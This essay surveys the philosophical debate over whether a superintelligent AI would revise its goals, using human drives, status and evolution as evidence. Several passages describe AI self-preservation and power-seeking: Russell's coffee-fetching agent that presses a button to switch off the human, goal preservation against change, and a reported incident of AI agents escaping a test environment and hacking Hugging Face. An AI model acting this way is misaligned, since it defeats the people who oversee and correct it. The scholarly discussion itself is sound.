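# Human beings as evidence on whether general intelligence revises its own goals

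## Why are people cited in the dispute over the goals of artificial minds?

Human beings want many things that they never chose to want. Hunger, lust and the wish for status helped their ancestors to reproduce, and people now use much of their intelligence to satisfy these urges. They also sometimes ask whether an urge is worth having, and some act against it by fasting, taking vows of celibacy or turning down a promotion. Philosophers have long argued over what this shows about reason and desire. More recently, the same facts have entered a dispute over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than people would examine its goals and perhaps drop them, or would keep pursuing the goals it began with. Humans are the most familiar example of general intelligence, so both sides cite them.

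### The orthogonality thesis

The dispute centres on a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent might have "more or less any final goal", whether it is dull or brilliant. A brilliant agent might therefore have no aim except to count the grains of sand on an island, calculate the decimals of pi for ever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

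A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), gives the example of money, which people want for the things they can buy with it. Bostrom mentions filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has an urge to do, but failing to file brings trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else a person might want. One way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to remove the further end and see whether the agent still wants the thing. Most people would lose interest in banknotes if shops stopped accepting them, but a miser who went on hoarding them would have turned money into a final goal. Clever agents change their instrumental goals all the time as they learn more, and Bostrom expects them to, but his thesis concerns only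 final goals.

The thesis is also more guarded than its examples suggest. Bostrom describes which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and does not claim that all of them are likely or easy to build. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions: a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also defines "intelligence" fairly narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, because the man could still be a superb planner. An agent can misjudge whether an end is worth pursuing, or never consider the question, and be no less intelligent in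 this sense.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) question that definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct what they take to be the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. The first premise, the "singularity claim", holds that AI could realistically come to greatly surpass human intelligence, and that people would not be able to control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that such an AI might have any goal at all. The AI might therefore have a goal that conflicts with human survival, so it poses an existential risk.

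Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. When Bostrom explains superintelligence, he extends human ability to an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. When he explains orthogonality, he uses "intelligence" to mean the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which they call instrumental intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had distilled more than seventy definitions of intelligence into a similar one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A chess program is a simple example of instrumental intelligence. It may search for winning moves better than any person, but it does not assess whether winning at chess is a good goal.

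With an index on each use of the word, *g* for general and *i* for instrumental, the argument reads as follows:

- Premise 1: Superintelligent$_g$ AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with any goals.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent$_{g,i}$ AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Written this way, the argument is invalid because both premises could be true and the conclusion false. The uncontrollable AI in Premise 1 has general intelligence, and Premise 2 does not cover which goals can go with that. The argument is still invalid if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, which Müller and Cannon think plausible. Suppose that general intelligence consists of skill at finding means plus other abilities, including the ability to weigh one's own ends. Premise 2 would then be true of the first component, but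 the others might still limit which goals the whole agent will keep. Müller and Cannon restated the worry without indices in the discussion under *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a summary that Cannon posted on the web forum LessWrong. The argument needs a single system that is both beyond human control and able to have any goal, and they doubt that one system can be both.

Müller and Cannon try to fix the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout, testing each sense in turn. If the word means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the problem is with the singularity claim. Programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games at a superhuman level, but they threaten nobody because their skill is limited to those games. To describe a dangerous chess program, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had to imagine one that also considers its electricity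 supply, its computing power, the psychology of its opponents and eventually the advantages of killing them. Müller and Cannon argue that such a program has stepped outside the frame of its task and is deciding afresh what is relevant.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. He may be very good at this and consider many things, including his own survival, but his problem of how to fight and stay alive is roughly the same from day to day. The general has to work out what the problem is. As the battlefield changes, she decides which goals matter now, and she may conclude that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI capable of overpowering humanity would need the general's kind of intelligence, and that it would then seem arbitrary to limit its thinking as defenders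 of the standard argument do. They imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. Those defenders suppose it could think that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon's example of a general who gives up a battle to win the war does not quite show a person revising a final goal. The general drops an instrumental goal for the sake of an end she keeps, which is what Bostrom expects of an intelligent agent. To illustrate the revision of a final goal, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning, and perhaps abandon it. Müller and Cannon come closer with a chess player who feels morally obliged to leave the board for a more important matter, though one could still say that the player cared about that matter all along.

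The remaining option is to read "intelligence" as general in both premises. The singularity claim then stands, but the orthogonality thesis has to hold for agents that can think about anything people can think about, including their own goals. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, and they cite people as their reason. They do not conclude that AI is safe. They warn that highly capable instrumental systems could do great damage in bad hands or through bad design, and they say of their own case that they "could well be wrong somewhere".

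### Four ways to deny that a general intelligence would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon argue that human beings reflect on their goals, often because two goals conflict and they have to decide which is more important, so a far superior intellect should be able to do the same. Everyday ideas about responsibility seem to presuppose this ability, since on a standard account people are responsible for an act only if they could respond to reasons for and against it. Müller and Cannon also ask the reader to imagine someone raised to have one of Bostrom's bizarre goals, such as counting grains of sand, who they say could think the goal over and revise it. This last example is invented, so it cannot count as evidence. One commenter on LessWrong objected that a child raised to make paperclips might only ever have wanted to please its parents, in which case giving up paperclips later would leave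 the child's final goals unchanged.

Someone who wants to keep the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence has, on Müller and Cannon's count, four things to say about such agents:

1. They are unable to reflect on their goals.
2. They are able to, but would not do so.
3. They would reflect, but would never revise their goals as a result.
4. They would reflect and revise, but would still not act on the revised goals.

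All four, they write, run against an empirical fact: "humans do sometimes reflect on goals, revise goals, and act accordingly".

Few dispute that people revise their goals. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, and that someone who decides to have a child may foresee loving the child for its own sake while not yet caring for children at all. The disagreement is about what this implies. One clear case of a person revising a goal is enough to refute the claim that no general intelligence can. It does not establish that a more intelligent agent would do so more often, or at all, and Müller and Cannon need something of that sort to weaken the standard argument. Bostrom had already cautioned that all human minds form a small cluster among possible minds. Dung replies that the thesis allows for agents able to reconsider their goals and requires only that an agent may have no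 motive to change them, since a change would usually be a loss by the standard of its current goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) answers the four denials one by one and concludes that the argument for existential risk is still very much worth taking seriously. The matter is still open. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues from how natural selection built values into living things that an intelligence cut off from values could not tell what is relevant to a problem.

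The other side also cites people as examples. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed to Adolf Hitler, the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, and a Buddhist seeking nirvana. All three are generally intelligent, but they want wildly different things and can stick to those aims for a very long time. On this view, human history shows how many goals a general intelligence can serve.

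Both uses of the human case are too quick, because "people revise their goals" combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. The four denials help separate these claims. We can turn each denial into a question about human beings, and each question needs a different kind of evidence.

A woman who has spent twenty years competing for status might consider whether status is worth wanting. A few well-described cases of people doing so would show that humans can. Whether she would do it depends on how often people examine their drives without a crisis or a preacher to prompt them, and whether more intelligent people do it more. If she does, her thinking may change what she wants or give her better justifications for wanting it, and an observer who hears only the justifications could mistake one for the other. The word "goal" is also ambiguous here. Müller and Cannon's list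 does not specify final goals, and they conceded in the LessWrong discussion that they "have no theory of goals". If the woman gives up competing for status because it was making her children unhappy, she may have revised a final goal, or she may have found out that status mattered less to her than her children did.

A person may sincerely decide that status is worthless and still compete for a better office. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Häggström rules it out for machines by definition, treating an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. No such definition is available for people, because a drive can keep influencing someone who has judged against it, as with a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes.

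## What does each side say human beings show?

Müller and Cannon base much of their case on people's ordinary ability to stop in the middle of a task and ask what it is for. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may let the child win. They describe the adult as moving between frames, each of which determines what counts as relevant to a problem. The adult moves from the frame of the chessboard, where only the moves matter, to a wider frame where the child matters too.

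### The person raised to count sand

Müller and Cannon apply this to final goals by imagining someone raised to count grains of sand, who could reconsider that goal. People can picture moral progress for themselves and their societies. They can even consider a change so deep that they cannot know beforehand what life after it would be like, as in the philosopher L. A. Paul's example of becoming a vampire.

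A superintelligence should be even better at such thinking. Müller and Cannon list what defenders of the standard argument must instead suppose the improved Go program can and cannot think. It can have four thoughts: the ideas about bribery and the off switch, that its chances improve the more it dominates the world, and that it should kill all humans because that would help it win. It supposedly cannot have ten others, including that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering and violate rights, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon find the line between the two lists arbitrary. A program must understand what people want in order to plan a bribe, and it is hard to see why a program that understands that much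 could not also think about ethics.

The closed list includes both predictions and evaluations, though. The thought that world domination may cause suffering is a prediction, and someone who fears AI has no reason to deny that a machine could make it. The real disagreement is about evaluations, such as the thought that it is better to keep promises.

The human examples support the inference only if people's reflection extends to their final goals. The adult at the chessboard probably wanted the child to be happy before the game began, in which case the adult remembered a goal rather than changing one. The ability to reflect must also be part of general intelligence itself, so that it increases with intelligence. If people reconsider their goals mainly because they are social animals with many competing urges, a mind without those urges might be far more intelligent than any person and never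 reconsider its goals. Stepping back also doesn't determine what someone will decide. Another parent might step back from the same game and decide to play hard, because children ought to learn how to lose.

### Why a paperclip maker would keep its goal

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, considers the four denials and accepts only part of one. He rejects the claim that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, because by definition it could. He also defines an AI's goal in a way that rules out revising its goals and then failing to act on the new ones.

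A clever agent will certainly think hard about its instrumental goals. Some of these, such as staying in existence, improving itself and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that intelligent agents will therefore tend to adopt them. Häggström leaves open whether the agent would also think about its final goal, and says this may depend on its design. Using "a bit of anthropomorphic reasoning", he suggests that people seem to find it useful now and then to look at their lives from the outside, and that they do so more than less intelligent animals. By a wild extrapolation, a superintelligence might do so even more. He grants that the human case favours Müller and Cannon on this point.

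He resists at the remaining denial, that an agent would reflect on its final goal and yet not revise it. His reason is the goal preservation argument, which he tells through a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible:

1. Something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips.
2. To compare the two goals, it needs a criterion that makes one goal better than another.
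3. It has not changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips.
4. The question it faces is therefore whether keeping the paperclip goal or switching to ecosystems would lead to more paperclips.
5. In most situations keeping the goal leads to more paperclips, so the machine keeps it.

The same reasoning works for any goal. Write $V_G$ for the value of an outcome as goal $G$ measures it. An agent with goal $G$ will replace it with another goal $H$ only if

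$$V_G(\text{a future spent pursuing } H) > V_G(\text{a future spent pursuing } G).$$

An agent that switches to pursuing $H$ will usually do worse by the standard of $G$ than one that keeps pursuing $G$, so the condition seldom holds. Greater intelligence does not help to satisfy it, because a more intelligent agent only compares the two futures more accurately.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not look beyond paperclips, see that ecosystems matter more by some more fundamental measure, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips for now, until you find a worthier goal by such-and-such a measure, and then pursue that".

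This answer generalizes the LessWrong commenter's point about the child who only wanted to please its parents. If the person raised to count sand gives up counting, she must have had a deeper goal all along. But the same could be said of anyone who has changed their mind about what to live for. Even a complete conversion could not count as revising a final goal, because any change would be taken as proof of a deeper one. The answer holds for machines whose goals people can write down in advance. Nobody can do this for a person, so for human beings the answer is more like a decision about how to use the word "final" than a discovery about motives.

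Häggström allows that a final goal can change in unusual conditions. He imagines that an even more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maker, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the ecosystem goal. If the paperclip maker refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip maker works out which answer leads to more paperclips and rewrites its own goal. It has reflected on its goal, revised it and will act on the new one, without learning anything about what is worth wanting. The example works if the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not if it follows functional decision theory, a newer proposal motivated partly by the aim of protecting agents from this kind of blackmail.

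Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, collect more such cases to distinguish two versions of Bostrom's thesis. The strong version says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in any given environment. The weak version requires only that each such combination be possible in some environment. The kidnapping is a counterexample only to the strong version, because the paperclip maker could have kept its goal if nobody had threatened it. The distinction is also useful for thinking about people. Someone who adopts a spouse's religion to save the marriage, and years later sincerely believes in it, may have changed goals for much the same reason as the paperclip maker. A biography that recorded only the conversion would make it look like moral insight.

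### Are flexible people confused?

Häggström has a separate answer to the two lists of thoughts. A thought can be open to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the sense that the machine can come to accept it. A superintelligence could consider all fourteen thoughts, since people can, but it would not necessarily accept them. People can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and the more intelligent they are, the less likely they are to conclude that it is. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, he argues, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Killing all humans, other things being equal, would not change the number of wins, so a machine that reasons well would reject the thought that killing them has negative utility.

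This leaves Häggström with human beings, who are intelligent and do change their goals. He suggests that their flexibility is a symptom of confusion. On this view, people worry so much about the meaning of life because they cannot see clearly what their final goals are, if they have any. Some try one aim after another until something feels right, and their uncertainty makes them easily influenced by friends, culture and other outside forces. The paperclip maker, by contrast, has a clear final goal. He thinks the people who come closest to its single-mindedness are addicts, such as a man who robs his mother to buy heroin.

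Häggström offers little evidence for this diagnosis, referring readers to an earlier paper of his own and to "pretty much any work of literary fiction". *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), the earlier paper, listed "the messy case of human motivations" among four possible weak points in the theory he defends, which combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence. His 2021 explanation of human motivations leaves that theory intact. The explanation could be tested. If flexibility comes from confusion, people who understand their own wants better should change their goals less. If it comes from intelligent reflection, as Müller and Cannon believe, people who reason better should change their goals more, or at least for better reasons. Both could be partly true, since an adolescent and a philosopher may change their aims for different reasons.

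### The concession about morality

Häggström evaluates everything in the Go machine example by the machine's own goal. He anticipates the objection that moral words might have a meaning that no agent's goal can alter, but a fixed meaning alone would not change the machine's behaviour. If "wrong" meant "forbidden by the Ten Commandments", the machine could work out that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway, because its goal concerns Go and not the Commandments.

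Morality would change the machine's goals only if three claims were all true. Objective moral truths would have to exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them (which Häggström calls moral cognitivism), and any such agent that had learned them would have to act on them (which he calls moral internalism). He names the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply. A paperclip maker in such a world could be expected to give up making paperclips, unless objective morality favoured making them.

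In answering Lindenfors, he assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. Whether it can is part of the dispute, and he also admits that his appeal to such a goal "has a bit of circularity to it". Müller and Cannon are open to a similar charge from the other side. They say that the human ability to reflect on ethical grounds leads to "ethical insight", and the word "insight" already implies that there is something to see. They add that Immanuel Kant expected greater rationality to bring both better moral understanding and a stronger motive to act on it, while David Hume denied this.

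Human behaviour can test some of these claims. An intelligent person who knew an act was wrong and felt no pull against it would be a counterexample to internalism. If careful thinkers from very different upbringings kept arriving at the same ends, that would be some evidence that reflection leads people to particular ends. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing an agent's final goal as a point that may move over time. Under the orthogonality thesis, the point could come to rest almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order it always comes to rest in the same place. There might also be a limited number of resting places, with the starting point determining which one the goal reaches.

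### The seller of titanium cubes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably be fatal to humanity, use a human example to argue for orthogonality in *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They ask the reader to imagine a competent person who desperately needs to sell large numbers of small titanium cubes to feed a family. This person, they argue, would not decide that titanium cubes are boring and switch to something else unless it paid as well.

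Yudkowsky and Soares use the seller to answer a common reaction to the paperclip story, which is that anything so clever would notice how pointless its work was. The seller is intelligent and still does a dull task for years. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the seller's brain would do the same calculations about producing and selling cubes whatever the reason for doing them. So for every mind that could make cubes efficiently in return for payment, there could be another in which the same calculations control its actions directly, with no payment or family involved. Similarly, one person can learn carpentry to build a table and another can learn it just as well for pleasure.

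The human example shows only that boredom does not make a sensible person abandon something she needs. The seller makes cubes to feed her family. If she thought about her final goal, she would be asking whether to feed her family, and would presumably decide that she should. Müller and Cannon could accept all of this. The idea of a mind that wants cubes for their own sake comes from an argument about how calculations and actions could be connected, and no human being in the story resembles such a mind.

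Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can talk each other into new values. In a footnote, they say it can make sense to tell a human being "I think you are valuing the wrong things", because people have "a whole meta-preference framework", a set of preferences about which preferences to have, and the speaker may share much of it. Such an argument can move someone in a way they never expected, and it may even feel to them as though they had been following a moral standard outside themselves. A machine that wants only cubes would not share the framework, so the argument would not persuade it. It might get top marks in an ethics exam and predict exactly which jokes people will laugh at without caring about goodness or finding anything funny.

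This account of human change is more generous than Häggström's, since people can revise their values without being confused. It also explains why the sand-counter might reconsider. She has the same preferences about her preferences as other people, and counting sand satisfies them poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for minds that rewrite themselves. In a dialogue between two alien birds, whose species evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, one bird grants that other aliens might want to grow and add new goals, but asks why they would pick the same goals as birds. This account is right only if people's preferences about their preferences come from their shared nature and upbringing. If they came from general intelligence instead, any sufficiently intelligent mind would share them, and Müller and Cannon's conclusion would follow.

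### Where the wish to dominate comes from

The psychologist Steven Pinker also uses the human case to argue that AI is less dangerous than many suppose. He thinks intelligence and the desire to dominate happen to occur together in our species, so the human record of conquest, enslavement and extermination doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would do the same. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes despots and psychopathic killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He finds it telling that so few prophets of disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems and with no wish to dominate anyone.

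In *We're told to fear robots*, which Popular Science adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that because natural selection is competitive, reasoning in human brains "comes bundled", to varying degrees, with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. In his view, a designed intelligence could just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* that cleverly barbecue themselves for people to eat.

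In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal win contests but doesn't make it want to compete. They cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us". They give no figures for this last claim, which is the most directly relevant to human beings.

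This argument relies on the orthogonality thesis. Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous" to intelligence. Bostrom would agree, but Müller and Cannon would object. In the 2018 piece, Pinker also writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence". His two statements are compatible if intelligence only balances goals that the agent already has. They are harder to reconcile if balancing goals sometimes means deciding that one of them is not worth having, which is how Müller and Cannon say people often come to reflect on their goals. If Heylighen is right that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", human intelligence and goals would also be very hard to separate.

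The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a machine can behave dangerously without wanting to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a copy of a Facebook discussion that followed Zador and LeCun's article, records his exchange with them. Russell describes a simple mathematical model of an agent with no hatred, ambition or survival instinct, whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button.

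LeCun answered that sensible designers would build in safeguards. He also argued that goals an agent adopts as a means are much weaker than hardwired ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. The comparison is not decisive, since an animal that finds its own food alone has little to gain by ruling others and would not seek power even if it were an excellent planner. Zador argued that people are "blinded" by their "own warped perspective". He said they readily think of killing as a solution because humans so often resort to it, though he thinks it is uncommon in the rest of nature.

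Human beings are better evidence than orangutans on whether clever agents seek power and self-improvement as means to other goals. Omohundro cited people's wish to improve themselves in support of his prediction that advanced AI would do the same. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that many people have no such wish and should count as evidence against the prediction. The Puritan preacher John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person fitter "to act for Satan", some people trade mental ability for other pleasures, and many walk away from high-powered careers. Anyone who keeps the prediction must suppose either that superintelligent machines would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that these people would seek power and self-improvement if they became superintelligent.

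The argument from Pinker, Zador and LeCun therefore requires not only that the wish to dominate evolved, but also that people without this wish leave power alone even when it would be useful to them. A campaigner who dislikes politics may still run for office to get a law passed, and is the human counterpart of Russell's coffee machine. If such cases are common, removing the evolved urge would remove only one reason for seeking power.

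The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a recent version of the argument. *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, describes the optimists' view that people might have to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but not one they had made themselves. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". He says evolved creatures have bundles of "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives" tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while programmed systems have narrow targets that depend on context. He accepts that natural selection among machines in the wild could eventually produce goals of the first kind. Readers responded by citing an incident from July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One reader argued, as Russell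 does, that the agents needed no malice, only great competence at optimising.

Boudry's description of evolved creatures is also a strong claim about people. If human drives were non-negotiable in every context, nobody would fast or take a vow of celibacy, and Müller and Cannon would have no human examples to cite. His argument would work just as well with the weaker claim that evolution gives people urges they do not choose and cannot simply delete, but leaves them some freedom over what to do about them.

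LeCun has since questioned whether human intelligence is general, which both Müller and Cannon and their critics assume. In a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that it "is not general at all". He says that evolution fitted it to what the species needed to survive, and that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. If he is right, Müller and Cannon cannot treat human reflection as an example of what general intelligence does, and Häggström cannot treat human confusion as a departure from what general intelligence does. The argument about dominance would be less affected, since it requires only that a species can be clever without wanting to rule.

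## What do evolved drives make people want, and can people override them?

Hardly anyone eats, flirts or works for promotion in order to leave descendants, so a person can leave few descendants without resisting any urge. A couple who use contraception, for example, may have all the sex they want but fewer children than they could. Whether such a couple has overridden their drives depends on what those drives make people want.

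### Why people have many urges and no wish for fitness

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", a distinction that most later writers use. An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped earlier generations to reproduce. A chance mutation changes how an animal's body or brain works. If the change leads to more surviving offspring, more animals in the next generation carry it, and over a very long time many such changes add up to an eye or an appetite. Natural selection cannot adjust one person's behaviour to that person's situation. People inherit the mechanisms that worked for their ancestors, and these keep operating whether or not they still lead to children.

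To explain why a woman called Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides ask what taste for salt she inherited, and how that taste suited the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, when most human evolution took place. Someone who thinks that people maximise fitness would instead ask how the salt helps Susan to reproduce.

Natural selection gave people separate desires for things like food and sex, rather than a single desire for fitness with eating and sex as means to it. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives two reasons. First, the fitness of an act depends on what happens long afterwards, so nobody can perceive it when deciding what to do. A brain has to rely on cues that used to go along with fitness, such as a sweet taste or a healthy-looking partner. Second, these cues are reliable only in some environments. For most of human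 history, children who grew up together were usually siblings, so a lack of sexual interest in childhood companions prevented incest. On the Israeli communal farms called kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together, and the same rule put them off suitable partners. A rule that maximised fitness in every environment could not depend on any cue, so it would do no better than guessing.

Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) give a third reason in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*. What counts as success differs too much between parts of life for one standard to cover them all. They imagine a program that chose foods for their kindness, or friends for their flavour and the calories in their flesh. On their account, people have separate standards for food, mates, dangers, children and status.

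These arguments work well against an infallible fitness calculator, but less well against a rough wish for many grandchildren, which would not have to be right in every environment. Tooby and Cosmides think that even a goal like having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. That seems too strong, since a king who wants a large dynasty can have that goal and pursue it by ordinary planning. Their arguments are more convincing as an explanation of why ancestors who had never heard of genes managed with simpler urges.

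Some of their colleagues disagreed. The anthropologist Paul Turke, following the biologist Richard Alexander, proposed that conscious planning is general enough to keep modern behaviour close to what fitness requires. Tooby and Cosmides replied that planning needs goals and ways of recognising when they are met, and that people get these from the ancestral past too. If so, a person judging whether a drive is worth having must use other standards with the same origin. This would limit the kind of reflection that Müller and Cannon describe without ruling it out. Tooby and colleagues accept that experience greatly enlarges the set of things people value, and a value learned late in life may differ greatly from any urge that a hunter-gatherer felt.

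### Sweet food and sex without children

The human taste for sweetness evolved before chocolate existed. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes taste buds as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operating in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, which breaks the old link between the two. A woman who drinks diet cola therefore satisfies both her sweet tooth and her wish to stay slim. If she refuses dessert, she does resist her sweet tooth, though often for the sake of her looks, and the wish to be attractive also has an evolutionary history.

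Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use ice cream, the sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception to argue that nobody could have used what selection favoured to predict what human beings would want, and that the wants of a trained AI will be just as hard to predict. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that this argument would apply to any descendants who differ from people today, and doubts that past selection is useless for prediction. The food examples give him some support, since someone who knew only that selection favours reproduction could not have predicted ice cream, but someone who also knew that people seek out sugar and fat could have made a good guess.

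Contraception likewise separates sex from reproduction. In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Daniel Pérusse studied a representative sample of men from an industrial society and found that men of higher status did not have more children. He then estimated each man's potential fertility from how often he had sex, and found that status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility. He concluded that high-status men would have had considerably more children if it were not for contraception and monogamy. Kanazawa, in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, found a similar pattern in a large American sample, where wealthy men had more partners and more sex than poor men, but no more children.

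The 62% is the highest figure Pérusse reports, and it concerns an estimate of conceptions that did not happen. Later studies have also complicated the finding about children. In several rich countries, men with more money have slightly more children, mainly because poorer men are more likely to have none. The broad pattern still fits Tooby and Cosmides's account better than the idea that people maximise fitness. Ambitious men still appear to pursue rank and sex much as men did before, but this no longer brings them many more children.

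The billions of people alive today could be taken as evidence that evolved drives have served human fitness extremely well. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues along these lines that the evolution of human intelligence was a great success by evolution's own measure. The population grew from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, and Tooby and Cosmides had already attributed most or all of that growth to better food production, public health and medicine, which kept more children alive. An increase on that scale could hide the effects of many drives that no longer lead to reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides also point out that the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family, and that hardly anyone outside the community took an interest in copying them.

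### Is status something people want for its own sake?

Psychologists distinguish the wish to dominate others, discussed in the previous section, from the wish for status. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others who think that person can help them reach their goals. People defer to the powerful, by contrast, because they have to. A boss who got the job through a relative may have a lot of power but very little status.

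Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from psychology, sociology, economics and public health to find out whether the wish for status is fundamental or just a preference, like a child's wish for ice cream. They set four conditions:

1. Having or lacking status must affect long-term well-being and health, not just passing moods.
2. The wish must guide a wide range of thoughts, feelings and actions.
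3. It must not derive from some other motive.
4. It must occur across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, although its strength may vary.

They conclude that the wish for status meets all four. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, a person one standard deviation higher in status reported well-being almost half a standard deviation higher, on average. After business students graduated and took jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status among their new colleagues. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, feeling respected was the best predictor of people's positive and negative feelings.

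The third condition matters most here because it comes close to testing whether status is a final goal. Anderson and colleagues argue that status still predicts well-being after accounting for how accepted people feel, contrary to some psychologists' view that people want status only because they want to belong. In one experiment, people who imagined meeting someone of lower standing then reported higher well-being, although they did not feel more accepted. This is good evidence that status does something for people that friendship does not, but weaker evidence that they want status for its own sake, since status also brings influence, privileges and first call on scarce resources. Because these benefits nearly always accompany status, it is hard to apply the first section's test of removing the further end and seeing whether the wish remains. The international survey also measured respect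 partly by asking whether people felt proud of something, and pride is already a pleasant feeling.

### A goal, or a feeling that teaches people a goal?

If people do want status for its own sake, evolution might have given them the abstract goal of high standing, or only certain feelings from which each person learns what to pursue. Eli Tyre started a dispute about this on LessWrong with a post called *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Tyre pointed out that people recognise and seek status whether it takes the form of money, technical skill, academic citations or military success. Many plan for decades to earn prestige in careers that did not exist in the ancestral world.

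Tyre later called the post badly written and defended a narrower claim, that an abstract concept can become a long-term goal that people apply their whole intelligence to reaching. Some people say that evolution could never have given human beings a desire for fitness, because it can attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin. Heterosexual men's desires fit this description fairly well, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually finds her no less attractive. Tyre argues that status does not fit, because nobody can list the sights and sounds that amount to it, and people work for prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

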